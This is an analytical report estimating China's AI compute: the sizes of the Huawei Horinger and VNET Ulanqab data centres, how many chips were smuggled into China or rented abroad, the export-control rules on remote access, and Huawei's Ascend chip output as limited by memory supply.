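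Epoch estimates that its directory contains about 45% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. The missing compute affects national totals more than the record for the largest data centre. *Largest AI Data Center*, the text accompanying Epoch's chart of that record, argues that few larger sites are likely to be missing, because the researchers looked for the largest ones first. The argument is weaker for China, where Epoch has fewer public documents to work from.

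### Horinger and Ulanqab

Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, became the best-known large AI data centre in China in November 2026, when Epoch AI estimated that it had 7% as much compute as Colossus 2. Epoch's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its compute as the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, with 170 MW of IT power. One building was running by June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by August 2026. Epoch took blurred colours on the cooling fans as a sign that the fans were turning.

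According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of Epoch's study, the 170 MW estimate corresponds to about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Epoch compared the estimate with the capacity of the site's substation (304 MW) and backup generators (230 MW). Both are larger, as expected for a campus that is still growing. These capacities show that the site could get the power, but not how many chips are using it.

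The 7% figure is out of date. It matches the earlier figure of 1,112,000 H100e for Colossus 2, but with the latest figure Horinger's share falls to 5.5%. It also compares the world's largest site with a Huawei campus that is not the largest in China. The Ulanqab campus of VNET, a Chinese data-centre company, is also in Inner Mongolia and is about 50% larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists it at 123,000 H100e and 221 MW.

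123,000 ÷ 1,475,000 ≈ 8.3%

By this measure, the largest American site has 12 times the compute of Ulanqab and 18 times that of Horinger. The first ratio compares two campuses rather than company holdings, so its closeness to the hyperscalers' 13 to 1 lead by ownership is a coincidence.

Ulanqab's figure is less certain than Horinger's. Huawei owns the chips at Horinger, so they are almost certainly Ascends. At Ulanqab, Epoch lists TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, as a speculative owner and user, and assumes that the chips are 910Cs. It also assumes that buildings are in use three months after they are finished, which allows time to install the servers. If Ulanqab instead held H20s and got as little compute per megawatt as Zhangbei, it would have about 42,000 H100e, less than Horinger.

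Both estimates also depend on Epoch's assumption about the 910C's 8-bit speed. If the chip were no faster at 8 bits than at 16, Ulanqab's figure would fall by half and Horinger's by nearly as much.

Epoch projects that Ulanqab will have 388,000 H100e in September 2027 and that Horinger will have 141,000 in February 2028. Xataka mentions a sister campus of Horinger at Wuhu, which is due to reach about 151,000 by December 2027. But in its June list, Epoch projected 3.7 million H100e at Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana by January 2028. If all these sites were finished on schedule, Ulanqab would have about a tenth of Hyperion's compute, and Horinger less than a twenty-fifth.

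None of this includes the clusters that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia, some of which may be larger than either campus.

### Reports of gigawatt sites in China

Some Chinese projects sound as large as the biggest American ones because reports give their power in gigawatts. A gigawatt figure may refer to the power the owner eventually plans to use, the power the finished buildings could supply, or the power the installed chips need. These differ a great deal at Horinger. One unconfirmed report says the campus could grow to as many as 50 buildings. According to Xataka, four buildings together have cooling for 286 MW. Three of the four are running, and Epoch estimates their power at 170 MW after allowing for empty racks, since only about 76% of the racks in the area are reportedly occupied.

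The Chinese AI developer Z.ai has finished a 1 GW data centre filled only with Chinese chips and has switched on part of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*. The article relies on a Bloomberg report with a single unnamed source, who did not disclose the location, cost or chip supplier. Z.ai has been using Huawei's chips, so Horinger, which has about 113,000 chips for 170 MW, offers a way to estimate how many chips the full site would contain.

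113,000 ÷ 170 × 1,000 ≈ 665,000 chips

81,000 ÷ 170 × 1,000 ≈ 476,000 H100e

If the gigawatt includes cooling, Epoch's usual adjustment (dividing by 1.4) lowers the estimate to about 475,000 chips, or 340,000 H100e. Even the unadjusted estimate is less than a third of Colossus 2's capacity.

Such a site would also be very hard to fill with chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips in 2025, so a single customer would need the equivalent of 58–82% of that year's shipments. It also quotes Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, as saying that the company can't meet demand even within China (*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). The same shortage could delay Ulanqab's expansion, which would take about 350,000 more 910Cs.

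So Z.ai probably has a very large building that is mostly empty. The site could still be large by Chinese standards, since it would overtake Ulanqab once it was a quarter to a third full. But Bloomberg's source mentioned only clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. If those chips are 910Cs, 10,000 equal about 7,600 H100e.

DeepSeek, whose project is at an earlier stage, reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia. TechNode, citing Bloomberg, attributes this to people familiar with the matter. Huawei rates the chip at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

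160,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 81,000 H100e

That equals Horinger's present size, or 5.5% of Colossus 2. Epoch expects Horinger's next building to use about 135 MW for 76,000 chips of the same type, so 160,000 would need about 285 MW. The rest of DeepSeek's gigawatt is for later growth. The timing depends on Huawei's production. DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference and has no current plans to train on them. If it keeps to this plan, the site will add to China's stock of AI compute without enabling a larger training run.

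### Training across several sites

Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually less than 10 km apart, though they may not be networked. The boundary between sites is therefore partly a matter of judgement. Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 are both in Memphis and have the same owner, but Epoch lists them separately. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives the older site 276,000 H100e, so counting the two together would raise the figure for the largest data centre by 19%.

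Developers can also train one model at several sites. Typically, groups of chips work on different batches of data, then combine their changes to the model before continuing. This exchange takes longer over long distances, so the chips either wait or combine their results less often, which can make training less effective. The amount of compute lost depends on the network and the training method, so adding up the H100e of linked sites doesn't give the size of an equivalent single cluster.

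Google is the main American example. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, September 2025) described Colossus 1 as the largest fully working "single-coherent cluster", but set Google apart for its skill at training across data centres. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* groups Google's neighbouring campuses and ranks the groups around Omaha and Columbus as the two largest in the industry.

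However, that ranking includes ordinary cloud computing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the Omaha site at 199,000 H100e. Adding Google's nearby sites at Papillion (80,000) and Council Bluffs (160,000) brings the total to about 439,000. Even if Google could use all these sites as one machine, they would have less than a third of Colossus 2's compute.

China has reason to try the same approach because its sites are smaller. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a state research network that links 40 cities and, according to its operators, achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl is a data-centre contractor, and its article doesn't provide an independent test of that figure. The figure also may not hold for training a frontier model, which puts unusually heavy demands on a network.

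If it did hold, and the owners of Ulanqab, Horinger and Zhangbei agreed to share, joining the three would give about 236,000 H100e, or 16% of Colossus 2. The largest Chinese training cluster that anyone has described is much smaller. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If each was as fast as a 910C, the cluster had about 38,000 H100e.

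If the links between data centres were good enough, a developer could use any chips it controls for the same training run, wherever they were. A country's total stock of chips would then matter more than the size of its largest site, and it could build more sites to evade a treaty that limited only their size.

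## How many smuggled and rented chips should be added to China's total?

Smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are the least certain parts of China's total. The central estimates for the end of 2025 are about 660,000 H100e smuggled and about 1 million rented, which together are one and a half times what Chinese companies had acquired through official channels. Either estimate could be wrong by a factor of two.

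Smuggled chips are in China and Chinese buyers hold them, so they should be added to China's total under any counting rule. Rented chips should be added only if a treaty counts chips by user.

### The alleged smuggling cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of smuggling. It starts with twelve cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists allege that someone diverted controlled chips towards China, excluding attempts known to have failed. These cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e.

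Two of the cases make up almost 90% of the compute. In one, US prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed it on to China. Epoch estimates that this was about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e, assuming half were B200s, which are about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. But the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China. It alleges more generally that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction ended up there.

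The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining chips, roughly 50,000 (about 111,000 H100e), could be in China, in storage, or in a building that Nvidia didn't check.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department investigated Megaspeed for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. On 23 November 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell them. The listing makes the allegation more credible, but it doesn't establish how many of the 50,000 chips reached China.

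The remaining ten cases add only about 30,000 H100e. The largest involves 10,000 H100s and the company Aperia, and the smallest involves six older chips and a college student.

What Nvidia knew about diversion to China is also in dispute. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in December 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of lying about what he knew. Nvidia's assurances would be weak evidence in any case, because most of the alleged diversion happened after it had sold the chips to a server maker or a cloud company. Nvidia now requires specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can track the location of its processors. This should improve future estimates, but it won't locate chips that disappeared in 2024.

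### Allowing for undetected smuggling

Some of the alleged chips may never have reached China, and some smuggling has never come to light. Epoch corrects for both. Simplified, the calculation is:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

For the first correction, Epoch assumes that the reporting as a whole is about 80% accurate, with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%. It also discounts the two big cases individually. It lets the Supermicro figure vary between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers, and the Megaspeed figure between zero and all 50,000 chips. Taking the midpoint of each range gives:

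(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000 H100e

The second correction has a much larger effect. Epoch's median assumption is that a quarter of smuggling has been detected. The table shows what different detection rates would imply. It is simplified because it uses midpoints, whereas Epoch's simulation repeatedly draws every input at random.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total if every allegation is true (H100e) | Total after the discounts (H100e) |
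|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The right-hand column is close to Epoch's result for this half of the model, which has a median of about 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. So almost all of that interval's width comes from uncertainty about the detection rate.

Epoch gives two different ranges for the detection rate. The main text has a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, while a footnote has 10% to 60%, with nearly the same median. The difference affects only the low end of the estimate, because a higher detection rate means less hidden smuggling. Replacing 80% with 60% in the table raises the lowest total from 190,000 to 255,000.

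Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips, so Epoch borrowed from research on other offences, which found that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch argues that these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. That is reasonable, since chip smugglers do leave invoices and customs forms. But the borrowed figures come from tax offices and auditors who had been looking for decades, whereas the Bureau of Industry and Security has policed AI chips only since late 2022 and on a small budget. The rate for chips seems at least as likely to be below 25% as above it.

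### Counting the sellers in China

The other half of Epoch's model starts with the sellers in China. Selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal there, so dealers advertise, and journalists can count them. In mid-2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25. The *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips and spoke to 11. One of the sellers described an order for 2,000 chips.

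The model multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one moves in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. It then scales up the result, because some companies import chips themselves without using a dealer. Epoch thinks that dealers handle about 82% of the trade. With values near the middle of each range (on a logarithmic scale), the calculation for 2024 is roughly:

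75 sellers × 1,600 chips ÷ 0.82 ≈ 146,000 chips

For 2025, Epoch widens its range for the number of sellers to 20 to 200, because fewer reporters were counting them. It also allows for much larger dealers between April and July, when the US had banned sales of the H20. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion of smuggled chips were sold in those months, nearly $400 million of it through one dealer, Gate of the Era. Over both years, this half of the model gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

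The headline estimate of 660,000 H100e is a weighted average of the two halves, with more weight on the alleged cases. Its 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and the low end is higher than that of either half. Averaging two uncertain numbers narrows the interval, which is justified if their errors are independent. Here the errors are partly shared, because five of the cases provide evidence for both halves, and some of the servers that the *Financial Times* found on sale may be the same ones that Supermicro's employees allegedly diverted.

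The true low end is therefore probably below 290,000. Epoch considers it almost certain that more than 300,000 H100e were smuggled, but the half of its model based on alleged cases leaves a 5% chance that the total was under 180,000. If most of Megaspeed's missing chips turned up in Malaysia, a total of 200,000 to 300,000 would be quite plausible.

### Are the other estimates independent?

ChinaTalk and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the two other main estimates. Both medians fall within Epoch's interval, and Epoch's median falls within both of their intervals. The table uses Epoch's conversion of the CNAS figure into H100e.

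| Estimate | 2024 (H100e) | 2025 (H100e) | Both years (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave the first of the three estimates, a median of around 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It simulates two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers and send them to China. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company abroad, buy large volumes directly from a server maker, and send some of the chips to China. Megaspeed would fit the second description if the allegations against it are true.

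As a simpler check, CNAS researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per single-card listing. That implied around 100,000 H100s on offer in December 2024. The researchers called these data patchy and probably unreliable. The figure would be too high if several dealers advertised the same shipment, and it leaves out chips already in use.

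For 2024, ChinaTalk's estimate uses the CNAS median of 140,000 chips. Aqib Zakaria counted each chip as one H100e and added the result of his own simulation for 2025. Epoch converts the same 140,000 chips to only 103,000 H100e, because CNAS assumed that about a third were A100s, an older and slower model. Using Epoch's conversion would lower ChinaTalk's total from 452,000 to about 415,000 H100e.

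Epoch also took its method of multiplying sellers by sales from CNAS's model, along with its ranges for the number of sellers in 2024 and their usual sales. For 2025, both Epoch and ChinaTalk rely on the Supermicro indictment and the *Financial Times* report. If CNAS misjudged the number of sellers, or if the Supermicro allegation is exaggerated, more than one of the estimates would be wrong in the same direction. The three teams used much the same evidence, so their agreement adds little to the case that their conclusions are right.

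The gap between ChinaTalk's and Epoch's estimates comes mainly from the type of chip. Epoch's median for 2025 is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's by number of chips but 54% higher in H100e. Epoch assumes that about half of the chips smuggled that year were B200s or the newer B300s, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s. The evidence favours Epoch, since the *Financial Times* found that the B200 was the most sought-after and most widely available model. Epoch's 660,000 is therefore a better central estimate than ChinaTalk's 452,000, although neither is precise.

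Smuggled chips may also deliver less computing power than they are rated for. Nvidia won't service them, and Zakaria thinks it is unclear whether other engineers can keep a large cluster of them running. An H100e count still includes chips that have broken until someone reports the failure.

### The trade gap with Malaysia

Customs records provide a check that doesn't depend on indictments or dealers. The $3.2 billion gap mentioned earlier, between the server imports China recorded from Malaysia and the exports Malaysia recorded, comes from a September 2026 analysis by Epoch AI. Epoch concluded that the pattern was consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia.

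Smuggled goods appear in Chinese customs data. The importer has broken American law, but not necessarily Chinese law, and so has less reason to hide the shipment from Chinese officials than the exporter has to hide it from Malaysian ones.

In Epoch's list of cases, $1 billion bought roughly between 44,000 H100e (at black-market prices) and 65,000 H100e (at manufacturers' prices).

3.2 × 44,000 ≈ 141,000 H100e

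3.2 × 65,000 ≈ 208,000 H100e

That is between a fifth and a third of the 660,000 median, a believable share for one country. The check makes very low totals less likely but can't rule them out, because two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and the servers may not all have contained AI chips. The $3.2 billion gap also can't simply be added to the alleged cases, because Megaspeed's missing chips, worth about $1.7 billion, were supposed to be in Malaysia and may account for half of it.

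### How much compute do Chinese companies rent?

Rented chips are harder to count than smuggled ones. Few rentals have ended up in court, and cloud companies keep their customer lists confidential. Zakaria asked the four major American providers what share of their compute serves companies based in China, and none would tell him.

His median of about 1 million H100e (range 600,000 to 1.8 million) comes from a simulation. He began with the clusters that Chinese companies have built or reserved abroad and gave each one a range of possible sizes. The range for INF Tech is narrow because its chip count is confirmed. For data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, he used tender documents and press reports. He then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered contracts, and this multiplier is the same kind of guess as Epoch's detection rate.

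Cassia King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) instead gives a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound, 670,000 H100e, is based on rentals that journalists have reported. The upper bound, about 9 million, is an estimate of everything Chinese companies could rent in principle. King starts with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves 16 million, and subtracting the compute that American frontier developers use leaves 11 million. Sorting through the buyers that Epoch groups as "Other" reduces the figure to 9 million.

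China can't really be renting the upper bound of 9 million H100e, because every other customer in the world would have to be renting nothing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, Anthropic 1.2 million, and the five largest American developers 6.1 million in total. At the upper bound, Chinese companies would be renting about 50% more than those five used. At ChinaTalk's median, they would together be renting slightly less than Anthropic used.

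King thinks the real figure is probably around 670,000 if the press reports are accurate. But that counts only the rentals reporters found, so it makes more sense as a minimum. Zakaria's figure is about 50% higher, roughly what one would expect from a method that allows for undiscovered contracts. However, the two estimates draw on overlapping press coverage, and King cites ChinaTalk's number in support of her own, so, like the smuggling estimates, they don't confirm each other.

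About 1 million H100e is a fair central estimate of the amount to add for the end of 2025. The lower bound is fairly certain, but the upper bound of 1.8 million depends heavily on how many contracts remain secret. ChinaTalk later put rented chips suitable for advanced training at 1.2 million for November 2026, which suggests that the total has grown since.

### ByteDance's clusters in Southeast Asia

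The largest single source of uncertainty in Zakaria's simulation is a cluster that ByteDance has with Oracle in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. His article doesn't give the cluster's size. As a hypothetical example, suppose an outsider could establish only that ByteDance used between 100 and 300 MW for computing there. The large American sites with Nvidia's latest chips get about 1,200 H100e from each megawatt used for computing. At that rate, the estimate for Johor would range from about 120,000 to 360,000 H100e.

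100 × 1,200 = 120,000 H100e

300 × 1,200 = 360,000 H100e

The difference of 240,000 H100e is nearly a quarter of ChinaTalk's rented total. Satellite images could narrow the range for the building's power, but they wouldn't show whether ByteDance used all of it or shared it with Oracle's other customers, and the count by user depends on that.

The total also depends on the type of chip. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. At 2.5 H100e each, these chips equal 37,500 H100e, but someone who mistook them for H100s would count only 15,000. Reaching a million H100e would take about 27 deals of this size, so the total depends mostly on a few very large clusters, such as the one in Johor, or on many smaller, unreported contracts.

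Other arrangements are difficult to classify. *The Wall Street Journal* has reported that ByteDance also works with Nvidia through a company called Aolani Cloud. Many contracts also cover capacity that doesn't exist yet. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese customers have signed five- to seven-year reservations for much of the compute that companies are building in Southeast Asia. Counting contracts instead of working chips would add this capacity to China's total before it is built.

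Malaysia may soon publish better data. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). These disclosures would help researchers estimate the size of the clusters, but not identify who rents them.

### Do rented chips belong in China's total?

The case for leaving rented chips out of China's total is that China doesn't control them. They are on foreign soil, and foreign companies usually own them. A change in American law or a cancelled contract could end China's access to a rented chip in Johor, while a smuggled chip in Shenzhen would keep working. For Washington, that is an advantage of renting. *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*, a CNAS commentary by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, recommends that policy.

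The case for counting smuggled and rented chips is that Chinese companies are using them to build models now. The Carnegie Endowment describes Alibaba and ByteDance training their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. After training, a company can copy the finished model to its own servers in China and keep using it even if it loses access to the rented chips. A cap meant to limit which models a country can produce would miss a lot if it excluded these chips.

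Zakaria doubted in the spring that rented compute was much use for large training runs, because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. This objection is weak, because if all the chips in a training run are in Johor, Malaysia, their distance from Beijing hardly matters. Latency would be a problem only if a company combined chips in Malaysia with chips in China. A reader made a similar point in a comment on the article and suggested that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

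It will soon be clearer how easily the United States could end this access. The remote-access rule described earlier took effect on 19 November 2026. WilmerHale says a data centre already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days to get a licence if it wants to continue, which makes the deadline 17 February 2027. The rule has no exception for data centres run by American companies, so the Oracle partnership isn't exempt.

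The rule still leaves several ways for Chinese companies to keep renting chips. It exempts data centres that only run commercial recommender systems for them, such as the software that chooses videos for a social-media feed, provided the exporter reports the arrangement. ByteDance is an obvious candidate for that exemption. A data centre can also rent up to the equivalent of about 758 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. And because the rule works through exports of hardware to foreign countries, it doesn't appear to cover chips that stay in the United States.

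The US government has also made it less clear what counts as legal renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security now argues that a rule from October 2023 already banned exporting chips to third countries to provide their computing power to Chinese companies. WilmerHale adds that, under this rule, an exporter needs a licence if a Chinese company is the sole user of a data centre's compute or uses more than half of it. If the bureau is right, some of the dedicated clusters in Southeast Asia breached export controls from the start, and a count that excluded illegal chips would have to exclude some rented ones too. Counting chips by physical location avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on whether they were exported legally.

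### The Remote Access Security Act

The bureau's authority to regulate rentals is uncertain. It earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it this power explicitly, and WilmerHale takes that support as a sign that the bureau thought it needed a new law. The bill's sponsors make the same argument in the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which points out that current export-control law doesn't explicitly address remote access. A cloud company that lost its Chinese customers could therefore challenge the new rule in court.

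The Act has not become law. The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, a legislative tracker, records that the House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and that it then went to the Senate Banking Committee. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a companion bill the previous month. The Senate had still not passed the Act in mid-November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. Unless the Senate acts before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

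Much of the bill's substance may still pass as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has approved every year for decades. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three other chip bills to the defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, includes provisions meant to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centres, Eastland reports. Both chambers still have to vote on the package.

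Some cloud companies may limit rentals to Chinese companies before the law requires it. Nvidia has told customers that it won't sell to anyone who rents more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to Mint. A provider in Johor that depends on new Nvidia chips could therefore lose its supplier for exceeding that limit, even if a court struck down the government's rule.

If the restrictions work, China's total by user could fall by several hundred thousand H100e in 2027 even if no chips move. Companies that lose their rented clusters might then replace some of that compute with smuggled chips. Epoch attributes part of the rise in smuggling in 2025 to tighter export controls, which gave Chinese buyers more reason to look for other sources.

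## How many AI chips does China make, and how well do they perform?

Chinese companies will depend more on chips designed in China if American restrictions cut off their access to rented and smuggled chips. The 904,000 H100e that ChinaTalk counted for Chinese designers came from about 2.4 million chips sold by the end of 2025. Huawei accounts for half of the chips and more than three quarters of the computing power.

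| Designer | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 0.34 |
| Huawei, Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 0.77 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Enflame, Iluvatar, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren | 195,000 | 36,700 | 0.19 |
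| Total | 2.4 million | 904,000 | 0.37 |

The chip counts are fairly reliable, at least for Huawei. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts Huawei's shipments at 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, a total only 5% higher than the table's. Shipment figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* suggest that T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon sold more than half of their chips to date in 2025. The counts for several of the smallest firms stop in June 2025, so the total is probably a little low.

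Converting the chips to H100e is harder. Huawei has never published specifications for the 910B chip itself, as *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) points out. That paper uses an outside estimate of about 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while *Ascend to Science* (2026) lists 295 trillion. Dividing by the H100's 16-bit rating gives two values for the same 600,000 chips:

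600,000 × 295 ÷ 989 ≈ 179,000 H100e

600,000 × 400 ÷ 989 ≈ 243,000 H100e

Hygon's K100 and K100-AI have similar names, so it can be hard to tell which chip a source refers to, but their published 16-bit ratings are 24.5 trillion and 192 trillion operations per second, respectively.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips come to 880,000 H100e, nearly as much computing power as all Chinese designers had sold by the end of 2025. Epoch based its estimate on how many chips each source of memory could supply. The H100e column below is approximate and uses Huawei's 8-bit rating for the Ascend 950.

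| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese, probably a slower type | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Korean stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The new 950 counts as half an H100, less than the older 910C. This is partly because Epoch's assumed 8-bit speed overstates the performance of the 910C, which has no built-in support for 8-bit floating-point numbers. The 950 may well be faster than the 910C on 8-bit work.

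Sales so far fit the forecast. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei shipments in China in the first half of 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. That is 38% of the forecast 1.5 million. In the first half of 2025, Huawei shipped just over 300,000, about 37% of that year's total, so it will reach the forecast if sales speed up in the second half as they did last year.

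The other Chinese firms are growing too, but from a low base. IDC gives T-Head 7% of the 2 million accelerators shipped in those six months, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, the four together shipped less than 70,000 H100e, though their newest chips may be faster than the ones ChinaTalk counted.

### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip consists of one or more processor dies, which do the arithmetic, with memory beside them. A foundry prints the dies on silicon wafers. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which a memory maker produces by stacking memory dies. A packaging company then mounts the processor dies and the HBM on a base with dense wiring. Huawei's 910C needs two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM, so a shortage of either limits production.

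Some dies on every wafer have defects, and a large die is more likely to contain one. If defects are spread evenly, the share of good dies (the yield) falls exponentially with size:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch's example is a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor with an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect density, the yield would be 18% for the 910C's dies, which are about 665 mm², and 35% for the 950's, which are about 400 mm². More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer. Ignoring waste at the edges, a standard 300 mm wafer would give about 19 good dies for the 910C or 62 for the 950. Epoch thinks this is probably why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller.

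These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that Huawei doesn't need much of the country's foundry capacity. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC, China's leading foundry, to be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Epoch's forecast includes 1.07 million 950s, each with two dies:

2,140,000 dies ÷ 62 per wafer ÷ 12 months ≈ 2,900 wafers a month

That is about 5% of SMIC's advanced capacity. If the yield were a third as high, Huawei would still need less than a sixth of that capacity.

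Packaging causes further losses. Epoch assumes that 80% of packages work, so a fifth of the processors and HBM that reach this stage go to waste. SMIC can replace the processors if it has spare capacity, but HBM is much harder to replace.

### The memory shortage

Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could produce more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for every processor die China could make, but only about 300,000 if it relied on Chinese HBM alone.

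Huawei has already shipped nearly twice that number in half a year. Most of the difference comes from memory that the lower forecast left out. In Epoch's estimate, half of the 2026 chips use slower memory, and another third use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. The limit on Chinese HBM was real, and the two forecasts nearly agree on its size. Patel and colleagues expected enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and Epoch expects enough for 240,000.

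The stockpile dates from late 2024, when the United States announced that it would restrict HBM exports to China and Chinese companies hurried to buy before the rule took effect. They accumulated about 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung. Epoch assumes that each held 16 GB and that 80% went to Huawei, then subtracts the memory in the chips Huawei made up to the end of 2025:

13 million × 16 GB × 0.8 = 166.4 million GB acquired

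(300,000 × 64 GB + 610,000 × 128 GB) ÷ 0.8 = 121.6 million GB used

(166.4 million − 121.6 million) × 0.8 ÷ 128 = 280,000 more 910Cs

The 0.8 in the second and third lines allows for failed packages. If Huawei's share of the stockpile were 90% instead of 80%, there would be enough left for 410,000 chips, and at 70% only enough for 150,000. Epoch adds 150,000 chips for HBM smuggled in 2025. It inferred the smuggling from unusually high revenue at two distributors and calls the estimate highly speculative. With or without the smuggled HBM, Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

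China's own HBM may not arrive in time to fill the gap. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* found in November that no Chinese company could yet make it in volume. Reportedly, only 20% to 30% of the most advanced HBM stacks made by CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, are usable, compared with about 70% at South Korea's SK hynix. CXMT planned limited production of that memory by the end of the year. XMC, the other Chinese supplier in Epoch's forecast, has no confirmed HBM production. Epoch's forecast of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM therefore looks optimistic. Without those chips, Huawei's output in 2026 would be about 760,000 H100e instead of 880,000.

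The type of memory in the 950PR, which makes up half of the year's chips, is uncertain. Huawei says it is HBM of its own design but doesn't say who makes it. Epoch thinks it is closer to the cheaper memory used in phones, because it is only half as fast as the 910C's memory and, in a photograph said to show the chip, sits too far from the processor to be HBM.

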